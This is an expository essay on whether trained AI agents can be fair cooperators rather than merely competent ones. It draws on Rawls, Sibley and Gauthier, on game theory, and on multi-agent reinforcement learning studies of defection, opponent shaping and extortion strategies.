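# Whether trained AI agents can be fair cooperators

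## What is the difference between a fair cooperator and a competent one?

Cooperation is an arrangement in which several parties each do a part and each expect to gain. A competent cooperator is good at getting what it wants from the others by choosing its goals sensibly, reading the situation correctly and bargaining hard when that helps it. A fair cooperator offers terms that one could expect every party to accept, provided the others do too, and it keeps those terms even when it would gain more by breaking them. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) called the competent cooperator rational and the fair one reasonable.

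Philosophers and economists drew the distinction between fair and competent cooperators with people in mind. It now also matters for software, because companies deploy programs that negotiate, buy goods and divide up work, and these programs learned their behavior in training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training can clearly produce competence, but it is harder to say whether it can produce fairness, partly because a competent agent that lacks any fairness will often do exactly what a fair one does.

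Suppose two agents, A and B, have done equal work on a job that pays ten units. They must agree on a split, in whole units, before the client pays. If they fail to agree, A can sell its work elsewhere for four units, while B gets nothing. If A is merely competent, it reasons that B will prefer one unit to none, so it offers one and keeps nine. It may offer more if B could warn other partners, or if the two will work together again next month, but only as much more as is worthwhile for A. If A is fair, it offers five, because they did equal work and it regards having another buyer as luck.

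Now suppose they settle on five each and the client pays all ten units to A. No court will hear the case and B cannot retaliate. The competent A keeps all ten, while the fair A passes five on to B.

### The rational and the reasonable

W. M. Sibley, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, used nearly the same case in his 1953 article "The Rational versus the Reasonable" (translated into Portuguese by Xavier, 2025). Two people have equal claims to a sales commission, and one of them, who is able to keep all of it, does. Sibley thought that we would call this person selfish and also unreasonable, especially if the other had protested. We would call the person irrational, in the sense of foolish, only if they had miscalculated and their selfishness ended up hurting them. Perhaps injustice always does backfire like this. The idea is as old as Plato's *Republic*, and David Gauthier tried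 again in 1986 to derive fairness from self-interest. But Sibley insisted that it takes a further argument to show that an unfair act is also foolish.

A rational agent, in Sibley's sense, understands the ends it pursues and how they affect its other ends and other people. When its ends conflict, it chooses the one it would prefer on informed reflection. It picks the most effective means that the evidence supports, then carries out its decision whatever its passing emotions. These requirements don't determine what its ends are. Sibley remarked that someone who puts an arm in the fire is not irrational if the aim is self-mutilation. Rationality does not imply selfishness either. According to Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, Rawls's rational agent can also have loyalties and may put a friend's welfare above its own. But the agent has this concern only for those it happens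 to be attached to, and the concern can lapse when its priorities change.

Any prudent egoist studies other people's interests, because those interests affect what the egoist can get. Sibley contrasted this with weighing their interests equally with one's own, as an impartial and sympathetic onlooker would. A reasonable person weighs them this way, and is willing to justify a choice by a principle to which everyone involved can appeal. Intelligence alone does not make someone willing to do this. A clever egoist will conclude only that it is in their interest to behave reasonably where misbehaviour is penalised.

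Rawls took up Sibley's distinction, as Xavier notes. Sibley had written about moral conduct in general, but Rawls wanted to know how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morals could still live under shared rules. Reasonable persons, Rawls (2005) wrote in *Political Liberalism*, "stand ready to offer fair terms of social cooperation between equals", and they keep such terms if others do, even when breaking them would be to their advantage. They also accept what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why thoughtful people go on disagreeing: evidence is complicated, people weigh values differently, their experiences differ, and their concepts are vague in borderline cases.

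An agent could meet some of these requirements and fail others. In the ten-unit case, A makes the offer before the client pays and has to hand over B's share afterwards, so A could make a fair offer and then fail to keep it. The condition "if others do" means that a reasonable A need not go on paying B as before if B has secretly sold the same work to a second client. The burdens of judgment enter when A and B disagree about what is fair. A might argue in good faith that four units are A's whatever happens, so the pair should divide only the six units that agreement adds, leaving A with seven and B with three. B might answer that equal work deserves equal pay, and neither would be cheating. An agent that feels free to impose its own view of fairness by force falls short of Rawls's standard even if its view is correct. *Justice as fairness* (Rawls, 2001) similarly holds that citizens act unreasonably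 when they use state power to enforce a religious doctrine, even one that may well be true.

A stronger bargaining position also does not justify worse terms for the weaker side. Rawls wrote that when the parties' claims rest on similar grounds, those who use their greater power to impose lesser rights on the rest are unreasonable, though given their interests "they may be perfectly rational". He was writing about citizens and the basic institutions of a democracy, and he did not offer a theory of bargaining. The distinction between reasonable and rational keeps its structure when applied to two bargaining programs, but it loses much of its original setting, above all the equality of citizens. Anyone who applies it to a new case therefore has to say in what respect the parties count as equals.

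The two words correspond to two capacities that Rawls called the moral powers. The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is worth having. The capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand principles of fair cooperation, apply them to cases, and act on them out of an effective desire to do so. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) quotes Rawls's reason for thinking that cooperation needs both. An agent with only the first, rational capacity has no sense of justice, so it does not see that other people's claims can have an "independent validity". It treats B's claim to five units only as a fact about B that helps predict what B will accept. *The Reasonable and the Rational Capacities in Political Analysis* (Clements and Hauptmann 2002) traces this thought to Kant, on whose view a merely rational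 agent can understand the moral law perfectly well and still find it "simply a curious idea".

Merely reasonable agents have the opposite defect, because they have no ends of their own to advance by cooperating. If A were such an agent, it could apply a fair rule to the ten units but would have no use for any of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that nobody would need to justify a split to it, since no split could set back its aims. A purchasing program does have ends, at least borrowed ones, because it pursues those of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

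### Fairness, altruism and the general good

Fairness in this sense is different from kindness. Clements and Hauptmann stress that people moved by a sense of fairness are promoting neither their own interests nor the general good. An altruistic A who cares only about B hands over all ten units, and may keep giving after B has cheated. An A who wants the largest total benefit gives each unit to whoever would get more out of it, even if that means keeping all ten. A fair A looks for a split that both could accept, is comfortable keeping its own share, and expects B to do the same.

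Sibley was closer to utilitarianism than Rawls was. Sibley's reasonable person settles disputes as an impartial onlooker would, and when a rich A takes the commission from a desperate B, that onlooker counts B's greater need against A. Sibley thought the utilitarian sum of pains and pleasures was relevant, though perhaps not sufficient. Rawls instead based reasonableness on reciprocity, where each person does their part because the others do theirs. A designer who rewards a group of AI agents for their combined score is aiming for something like Sibley's onlooker, and may get agents that sacrifice one partner to raise the total.

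Firm attachment to principle is not enough for fairness either. Clements and Hauptmann see the same capacity in the slave-owner who invokes racial superiority and the inquisitor who invokes the will of God, since both justify their treatment of others by some conception of right. They use "reasonable" more broadly than Rawls, who kept it for people willing to offer fair terms. Their examples still show that an agent can follow its rules consistently even when the rules are bad.

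### Keeping terms because they are fair

Rawls's sense of justice includes a desire to act "from (and not merely in accordance with)" the principles of justice. Suppose two agents each pay B five units, one because five is fair and the other because B has a good lawyer. Both act in accordance with the principle, but only the first acts from it. Their payments look the same as long as B has a good lawyer. A single payment also couldn't settle whether a machine can act from a principle at all.

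An agreement that rests on the lawyer is what Rawls called a modus vivendi, one that lasts only while it serves each party's interests. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Each makes sure that neither would gain by breaking the treaty and that everyone knows this, and each stays ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other in this way in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration would have ended wherever either faith became dominant. Rawls's test of whether the parties support an arrangement on its merits is whether they still support it when the balance of power shifts.

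Rawls thought that citizens who first accept fair institutions out of prudence, as a modus vivendi, may come to value them over generations, because people tend to respond to fairness with fairness and to trust those who evidently do their part. This is a claim about human psychology, and a trained program may not share the tendency.

Basu doubts that prudence and principle lead to such different conduct. Drawing on formal models of democracies in which obeying the rules serves each citizen's interest, Basu argues that purely rational citizens can restrain themselves, give weight to the concerns of the whole polity, bear the burdens of cooperative citizenship, and continue to do so as political power changes hands. Basu disputes only Rawls's claims about the behaviour that follows from the two kinds of reasoning, not his account of what they rest on. If Basu is right, an observer can learn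 rather little about disposition from good conduct under well-built institutions. But the models depend on the incentives those institutions provide. In a one-off deal that nobody can enforce, like the one in which A holds B's five units, the merely rational agent has no reason to pay, and the two kinds of agent behave differently again.

### What ordinary speakers mean by the words

Psychological studies suggest that ordinary speakers also draw Rawls and Sibley's distinction between "rational" and "reasonable". *When “Reasonable” Trumps “Rational”*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, describes results from the dictator game, in which one participant gets $10 and may share any part of it with an anonymous stranger who has no say. When the researchers told participants to be rational, most shared little or nothing. When told to be reasonable, most shared half. People who described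 themselves as rational were unlikely to share anything, and people who described themselves as reasonable were more likely to give half.

The team found the difference between the two kinds of judgement in North America and in Pakistan, where they worked with bankers, street merchants and residents of remote villages. It also appeared in other economic games. In news, television and books, the team found that "rational" appeared alongside words like "self-interest" and "numbers", and "reasonable" alongside words like "care" and "accommodation".

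The everyday sense of "reasonable" is looser than Rawls's and means a pragmatic balance between one's own goals and fairness. Giving a stranger five dollars is not the same as keeping a bargain against one's own interests. The results matter for experiments on language models because these systems learn from human writing. An experimenter who tells a model to "be rational" has reason to suspect that the word itself pushes the model towards selfish play.

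### Learned agents and the games that test them

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training. Reinforcement learning is one main method. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each step receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in most modern systems the policy is a neural network with a great many adjustable parameters. The training algorithm changes those parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Over many rounds it pushes up the expected value of

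r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A partner's gains appear nowhere in this sum unless the designer writes them into the reward or they happen to affect the agent's own. So the method has an obvious kinship with Rawls's rational capacity, although a policy that earns high reward need not contain any goal resembling the reward.

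Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of human writing, and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to be useful. A language-model agent is a language model inside software that gives it memory, planning and tools. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar name Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the most widely used agents. They doubt that today's agents have the two moral powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also point out that Rawls attributed the powers to persons over a complete life. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes and then stops can hardly have a stable disposition of any sort, which is one reason memory and continuity matter to whether an agent is fair.

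Researchers mostly study such agents in games. A central idea in game theory is equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be unfair, and it can also be bad for everyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means benefiting themselves at their partner's expense. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

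| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players get 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Situations with this structure are called social dilemmas.

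The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players have ten units each and can put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only half a unit for each unit they contribute, so each gains by contributing nothing. If all four contribute nothing, they finish with ten units each, whereas they would finish with twenty if they all contributed everything. A lone free rider among three full contributors finishes with twenty-five and leaves the others with fifteen each.

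In both games the fair outcome is fairly obvious and nobody proposes anything, so they are better suited to studying restraint than offers. To study offers, researchers use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide, say, ten units, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about units will accept one, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer one. A proposer who offers five may be fair, or may fear that an offended responder will refuse. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, which removes that fear. An agent that offers five in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game was probably trying to avoid a refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the stranger in a dictator game has usually done nothing to earn a share, so giving there may express generosity more than fairness.

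Instead of asking broadly whether a learned agent is fair, an experimenter can use tools like these to test whether it offers fair terms and whether it keeps the terms it agrees to. To test the first, the experimenter varies a source of power that has no bearing on anyone's claim, such as which side can hold out longer, and records whether the offers change with it. To test the second, the experimenter waits until the parties have reached an agreement and the partner has done its part, then makes a breach profitable and safe. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. A hard bargainer may push B down to a single unit but deliver it on time, while a more agreeable agent may offer five units and never send them.

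## Is fairness just far-sighted self-interest?

If a clever enough self-interested agent would offer fair terms and keep them, developers could train for competence alone and fairness would follow. There are two main arguments that it would. Game theorists have shown that agents who expect to meet again often gain by cooperating. The philosopher David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, argued that even agents who meet only once do better if they are genuinely disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition. Both arguments are better at explaining why a self-interested agent would keep an agreement than why the agreement would be fair.

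### Players who meet again

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round. As before, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. As in reinforcement learning, γ sets how much later payoffs count, and a value close to 1 means the player is patient or another round is very likely. Each player uses the strategy game theorists call the grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and defect forever after that.

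A player who sticks to cooperation gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, and therefore

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 units now and loses 2 in every later round, so a self-interested player has reason to cooperate only if it values all the later rounds together at least as much as this one. With γ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so the player would cooperate even with no sense of justice. With γ at 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the same player would defect.

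An open end is essential to cooperation between selfish players. If both know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection there, so both defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 then can't secure cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about the partner can sustain cooperation for a while. As Clements and Hauptmann explain, a selfish player who suspects that its partner is an altruist may do best to cooperate until the final round, looking just like a fair player, and defect only then.

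### Why patience does not guarantee fair terms

The same threat of retaliation can sustain many other arrangements. In a repeated game, each player has a minimum average payoff that the others cannot push them below. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, provided that each player gets more than their minimum.

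So A could propose that B cooperate in every round while A defects in odd-numbered rounds and cooperates in even-numbered ones. If B ever departs from the pattern, A defects forever. If B complies, A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5.

B is most tempted to cheat in the even rounds, when it could defect against a cooperating A and take 5. Complying from then on is worth 3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + …, or 3/(1 − γ²), while defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). B complies if 4γ² − γ − 2 ≥ 0, which requires γ to be at least about 0.84. At that level, A has nothing to gain by departing from the pattern either.

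Equal cooperation needed a γ of only 0.5. If B is moderately patient, with a γ of 0.7, it can therefore take part in the fair arrangement but not in A's lopsided one. Making B more patient makes it easier to exploit. If both players are extremely patient, A can push B's average almost down to 1 and raise its own to about 4.3. Requiring efficiency doesn't rule out these arrangements, because no change would raise B's average without lowering A's. A's threat is to retaliate if B insists on equal terms.

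How well a reciprocating program does depends on which other programs are playing. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, experts submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. People often cite this result as evidence that decency pays when players meet repeatedly, but Axelrod was cautious about that conclusion. Clements and Hauptmann quote his calculation that if only the top half of the programs had taken part, tit for tat would have come fourth, behind three programs that would each defect before their partner did.

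### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier wanted a reason to cooperate that would hold for someone who faces such a dilemma "once and only once in her life", with no reputation to protect. He compared an egoist, who always makes the best response to what others are likely to do, with a conditional cooperator, who cooperates when she expects her partner to cooperate and defects when she doesn't. An egoist who meets a willing cooperator gains more than a conditional cooperator would. But if cooperators can recognise egoists, they will refuse to cooperate with them, so the conditional cooperator "finds herself with opportunities that the egoist lacks".

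In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called the egoist a straightforward maximiser and the conditional cooperator a constrained maximiser. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) emphasises that a constrained maximiser compares what she can expect from cooperating, given how likely the others are to cooperate, with the outcome if nobody cooperated. She doesn't ask whether she could get more by cheating. She cooperates if cooperating is the better of the two and the joint plan gives her roughly what a fair bargain would. Experimenters who study whether language models keep contracts use a similar but simpler strategy as a baseline, a program that complies until the other side breaks the agreement.

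Gauthier first assumed that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for cheating a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. If half the population are constrained maximisers, each of them gets 2/3 in half her encounters and 1/3 in the rest, which averages 1/2. A straightforward maximiser cannot cheat anyone, so she always gets 1/3.

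Real people can read each other only partly, and Gauthier called them translucent. His fuller argument uses three probabilities:

- r is the chance that a random partner is constrained.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets cheated.

When there is neither recognition nor exploitation, both players defect and get u. Mutual cooperation gives each of them v. The expected payoffs are then

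constrained: u + rp(v − u) − (1 − r)qu

straightforward: u + rq(1 − u).

The constrained maximiser gains from recognised partners and loses to cheats, while the straightforward maximiser gains only from victims. Being constrained pays when

p/q > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u / [r(v − u)].

With u = 1/3 and v = 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r. If half the population is constrained, it equals 3, so recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation for constrained maximisers to do better. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximiser expects about 0.42 and a straightforward maximiser about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.43.

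The required ratio rises as constrained maximisers become rarer. When they make up a tenth of the population, it must exceed 11, so a few cooperators among many cheats need to be very good at telling the two apart. Even when everyone is constrained, the ratio must exceed 2, or a lone cheat would do better than the cooperators. The argument does not show that any particular population of people or programs will meet this requirement, and Gauthier treated that as an empirical matter.

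### Gauthier's account of fair terms

The folk theorem leaves open which of many agreements the players will reach. Gauthier tried to close this gap with a rule he called minimax relative concession, whose steps *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on his theory, sets out. Each party starts from what it would have without a deal and claims the most it could get from one. The claims add up to more than there is, so both must give something up. A party's relative concession is the amount it gives up divided by the difference between its claim and its starting point. The rule picks the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. (Economists have proposed other rules, and a later section compares them.)

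In the earlier ten-unit job, A could sell its work elsewhere for four units and B has no other buyer. A can claim up to ten units, and B can claim at most six because A won't accept less than four. If A receives x units, its relative concession is (10 − x)/6 and B's is (x − 4)/6. These are equal at x = 7, so A gets seven and B three, and each has conceded half of what it hoped to gain. Gauthier's rule therefore gives the split that A defended earlier.

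Whether the rule favours A depends on how A got its advantage. Gauthier adapted a condition from John Locke, the Lockean proviso, which forbids anyone to improve their own position by worsening another's. If A had frightened off a buyer who would have paid B four units as well, the bargain would have to start from four units each, and the rule would divide the ten equally. A also can't profit from being the better haggler, because ideally rational representatives strike the bargain for both parties. Unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, A and B know their own talents and interests.

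Gauthier thought self-interest supports the proviso. His example is a society of masters and slaves in which the masters propose to abolish slavery on terms that still favour them. The slaves will agree to anything that improves their lot. Once free, though, they have no reason to keep an agreement they accepted only because of earlier coercion. Masters who want a lasting agreement must therefore bargain from a starting point that doesn't include the gains of coercion.

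This supports the proviso only where the weaker side can later back out of the agreement. Masters who can keep watching and punishing their former slaves may do better with the unfair terms. They may have to pay for guards, but whether guards would cost them more than fair terms depends on wages and weapons.

### Would a self-interested agent adopt the disposition?

A self-interested agent could instead pretend to be a cooperator, and Gauthier granted that this is sometimes rational. But he argued that others may see through the pretence, or the psychological strain may be too great, so the best way to enjoy the benefits of cooperation is to be a real cooperator. A program may not feel the strain that humans do, so when applied to a program, his argument depends almost entirely on how well others can detect pretence.

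There are also more than two dispositions to choose from. As Mintoff notes, showing that constrained maximisation beats straightforward maximisation proves that it is the best choice only if every other disposition is worse. One rival is an excellent reciprocator but unfair, because it would cooperate with partners who insist on it and cheat those who would cooperate regardless. Wherever there are such trusting partners, this agent earns more than Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which does not cheat them.

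Mintoff found a gap even in the easy case where dispositions are fully visible. If you and I each cooperate only when we expect the other to, we may both wait and fail to cooperate. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking instead for something that can be identified independently, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second.

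Another difficulty is that Gauthier's formula treats the proportion of constrained maximisers as fixed while one agent chooses its disposition. Franssen argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the reasoning therefore suits a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. As it stands, the argument does not cover two rational actors who choose their dispositions at the same time, because each would have to consider how the other will choose. It may roughly fit a company that releases one agent into a settled market, but it does not fit several companies that train agents against one another.

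### Keeping the agreement when the moment comes

Even if it pays to acquire the disposition, Gauthier needs a further step, which MacIntosh sets out in *Two Gauthiers?*: if the disposition is rational, then acting on it is rational too. Many critics reject this step. Deterrence, to which Gauthier also applied his theory, shows why. A country may be safer if it is truly disposed to answer an attack with ruinous retaliation, because its enemies will then not attack. But if an enemy attacks anyway, retaliating brings only more ruin. One may think that it was rational to have the disposition but would still be irrational to act on it.

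The same worry arises once the client has paid A all ten units, including B's five. A's trustworthy character helped A by making B willing to join in, but B has already joined. A can now either keep all ten units or give B five and keep the other five.

The philosopher Edward McClennen used his theory of resolute choice to defend keeping the agreement. A resolute agent chooses the best available plan and later carries it out because it chose it, unless something unforeseen has happened. He contrasted this with a sophisticated agent, which predicts how it will be tempted later and avoids any plan it won't carry through. If B can read A well, both know that a sophisticated A would keep the ten units, so they make no deal and A sells its work elsewhere for four. A resolute A makes the deal, pays B and ends up with five. The resolute agent does better by its own standards, without having to pay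 for a lawyer or some other way to bind itself.

The disagreement is about what an agent should evaluate when it acts. If it should look only at the consequences still to come, A ought to keep the money, but if it may judge its act as part of a plan that was better than any alternative, A has a reason to pay. McClennen's argument gives a self-interested agent a real reason to keep its word, and it fits the case where B can see what A is like. But if B is so trusting that it would have worked with A anyway, a fair A would still pay, while a self-interested A gains nothing from its resolve and could have planned from the start to keep all ten.

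Resolute choice also tells A nothing about what to offer. A could be just as resolute about paying B one unit and keeping nine.

### Rawls's reply

Rawls denied that Gauthier could derive the reasonable from the rational. Gauthier's lecture began with a line from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that made the theory of justice part of the theory of rational choice. Rawls later withdrew that line as an error. In *Political Liberalism* he treated the reasonable and the rational as two basic ideas, neither derived from the other, and named Gauthier's theory as a serious attempt to derive the first from the second. He admitted that he could not prove all such attempts must fail, but he conjectured that any that seem to succeed rely somewhere on conditions that already express the reasonable.

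The Lockean proviso is a natural candidate for such a condition. It removes the gains of coercion before bargaining begins, as a reasonable person would want. Gauthier defends it on grounds of stability, but that defense fails where the strong can easily enforce unfair terms. Either the proviso still applies there, in which case something other than self-interest supports it, or it doesn't, and a perfectly rational agent may impose terms that nobody else could accept.

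Clements and Hauptmann used Rawls's distinction to criticize rational choice theory, the branch of social science that explains conduct as the efficient pursuit of interests. They count Gauthier among those who explain fair arrangements as rational solutions to problems like the prisoner's dilemma. In their view, such theorists can't make good sense of how people behave in experiments. Early experimenters attributed cooperation to confusion about the rules. Later ones proposed that some participants had preferences about other people's payoffs, which makes fairness look like an odd taste.

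Their best evidence comes from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, who designed public goods experiments to bring out as much free riding as possible. Participants still contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their resources. When Marwell and Ames asked them what a fair contribution would be and how much they cared about fairness, the answers explained the contributions better than the theory of free riding did. First-year economics graduate students gave only about 20 per cent. More than a third of them refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify.

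These results make it hard to believe that people cooperate because they have worked out that it benefits them. They don't refute Gauthier's claim, though, because he was asking whether self-interest could justify a fair disposition, regardless of why people have one. A disposition can spread because it benefits those who have it, even if none of them thinks about the benefit.

### Conditional cooperation in an evolutionary contest

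Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, tested whether such a disposition could spread. They built an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which cares about other players to the extent that it believes they are like itself. With a single partner B, agent A picks the action that maximises

U = R(A) + b × R(B),

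where R(A) and R(B) are the two payoffs and b is the probability, in A's estimate, that B has the same utility function. A starts with b at 0.5 and updates it from what B does, using Bayes' rule. It takes the context into account. If B refuses to help, A becomes more suspicious, but much less so if A had just refused to help B, since B may only have been reciprocating.

The researchers generated an endless variety of games in which one player could usually give up something to provide another with a larger benefit. They put Bayesian Reciprocators in a population of ten with selfish players and unconditional altruists, and let players copy the types that scored highest. Selfish players came to dominate when each pair played fewer than three games, but the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when pairs played three or more. It also won when players met only once, as long as enough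 others were watching. In that case, selfish players took over if observers misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of what they saw. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat tit for tat and other well-known strategies under most conditions.

This is good evidence for part of what Gauthier claimed. An agent that sometimes gives up payoffs for its partner's sake can outcompete one that never does, and others can infer its disposition from its conduct. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues go further and argue that an agent cannot fake this conduct without adopting the disposition. Their contest did not fully test that claim, because their selfish player simply takes the best payoff in the current game. A patient egoist who behaves well now to gain later, and stops when good behavior no longer benefits it, is much harder to detect.

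The Bayesian Reciprocator is also some way from being fair. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of those it recognises as its own type. Unconditional altruists are a different type, so by the formula, once the agent is sure that B is an altruist, b falls to zero and the agent stops caring what happens to B, however generously B has treated it. By contrast, Rawls's reasonable person owes fair treatment to anyone who keeps fair terms.

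The formula also doesn't favour equal shares. If the agent holds the ten units from the shared job and passes B some of them, its utility is what it keeps plus b times what B receives. Unless b is exactly 1, it does best to keep all ten. If b is exactly 1, every split has the same value to it. This problem did not come up in the generated games, because each gift there was worth more to the receiver than what the giver gave up. The researchers mention that future work could add fairness, but they did run the Bayesian Reciprocator against a player that tried to keep its total payoffs equal to its partners', and that player lost.

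## What do agents learn when each is rewarded only for its own gains?

The Bayesian Reciprocator sometimes gave up payoffs for a partner because its designers had included the partner's payoff in its utility function. Many experimenters instead reward each agent only for its own gains, which is a fairly direct test of whether self-interest leads trained agents to fairness.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

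In independent reinforcement learning, each agent has its own policy and its own reward, and it treats the other agents as part of the environment. Training is a loop. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies. Each agent's training algorithm then estimates how small changes to that agent's parameters would have changed its own total reward if everyone else had played the same way. It moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the reward, and the agents play again. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent trained like this a naive learner and write the update as

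θ_A ← θ_A + δ · ∂V_A/∂θ_A,

where θ_A stands for A's parameters, V_A for its expected reward and δ for the size of the step.

Suppose A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A's expected payoff is

V_A = 3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 + 4y − x − xy.

Let x and y be the probabilities that A and B cooperate. Raising x changes A's expected payoff at a rate of −(1 + y), which is negative whatever B does, so every update makes A cooperate less. B's updates lower y for the same reason, and both end up defecting. A would gain much more from a rise in y, at a rate of 4 − x, but A's updates can only change x.

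Agents that remember the last round could in principle learn tit for tat and escape mutual defection. But early in training, B's moves are close to random and hardly depend on what A did, so A averages 3 by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Once both mostly defect, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners fifty times on a version of the game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The learners averaged −1.98.

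*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied the problem in a small video game called Gathering instead of a payoff table. Two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and new apples appear after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no reward directly, but the shooter can take all the apples while the rival is out. The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired little when apples came back quickly, and often when apples were scarce or the rival was removed for longer. Someone who saw the agents only when apples were plentiful might have mistaken their behavior for restraint.

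Language models differ in that they have already picked up human norms from text and later training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether those norms would survive independent reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three social dilemmas, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand of rock-paper-scissors and 1 to the other, and each player sees only its own hand. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If they tell the truth and the coins always go to the winner, each averages about 50 a round. The trained models told the truth about their hands, but both then claimed every coin, so each averaged 27.5.

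### Shaping what the partner learns

Foerster and colleagues proposed that A should take account of how B learns. Their method, known as LOLA, evaluates A's policy against B as it will be after its next update:

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B) ≈ V_A(θ_A, θ_B) + Δθ_B · ∂V_A/∂θ_B.

Here Δθ_B is a naive step in the direction that raises B's reward, which depends partly on A's policy. LOLA therefore adds a term to A's update that multiplies how much A gains from a change in B's policy by how much A can influence that change. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

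Shaping would not help agents without memory. Raising y lowers B's payoff at a rate of 1 + x, so the more A cooperates, the more B gains by defecting. But if A remembers the last round, it can play tit for tat. B then earns more by cooperating, so its next update makes it more likely to cooperate.

Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation, and 81 per cent played tit for tat, compared with 21 per cent of naive learners. Against a naive learner, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. The LOLA learner had the same reward and method in both pairings, but it shared the gains evenly only with a partner that could shape its learning in return.

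### Extortion

As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012 that some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. These strategies depend only on the last round. An extortionate strategy sets the relationship so that any improvement over mutual defection benefits its user more than the partner.

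Suppose A wants three times B's gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after A cooperated and B defected
- 7/26 after A defected and B cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If B always cooperates, then in the long run A cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and defects in the other four. A averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 per round, and B averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Mutual defection would have given each 1, so A gains 2.73 and B gains 0.91. If B protests by always defecting, both soon get 1. B can raise its payoff only by cooperating more, which raises A's payoff by three times as much.

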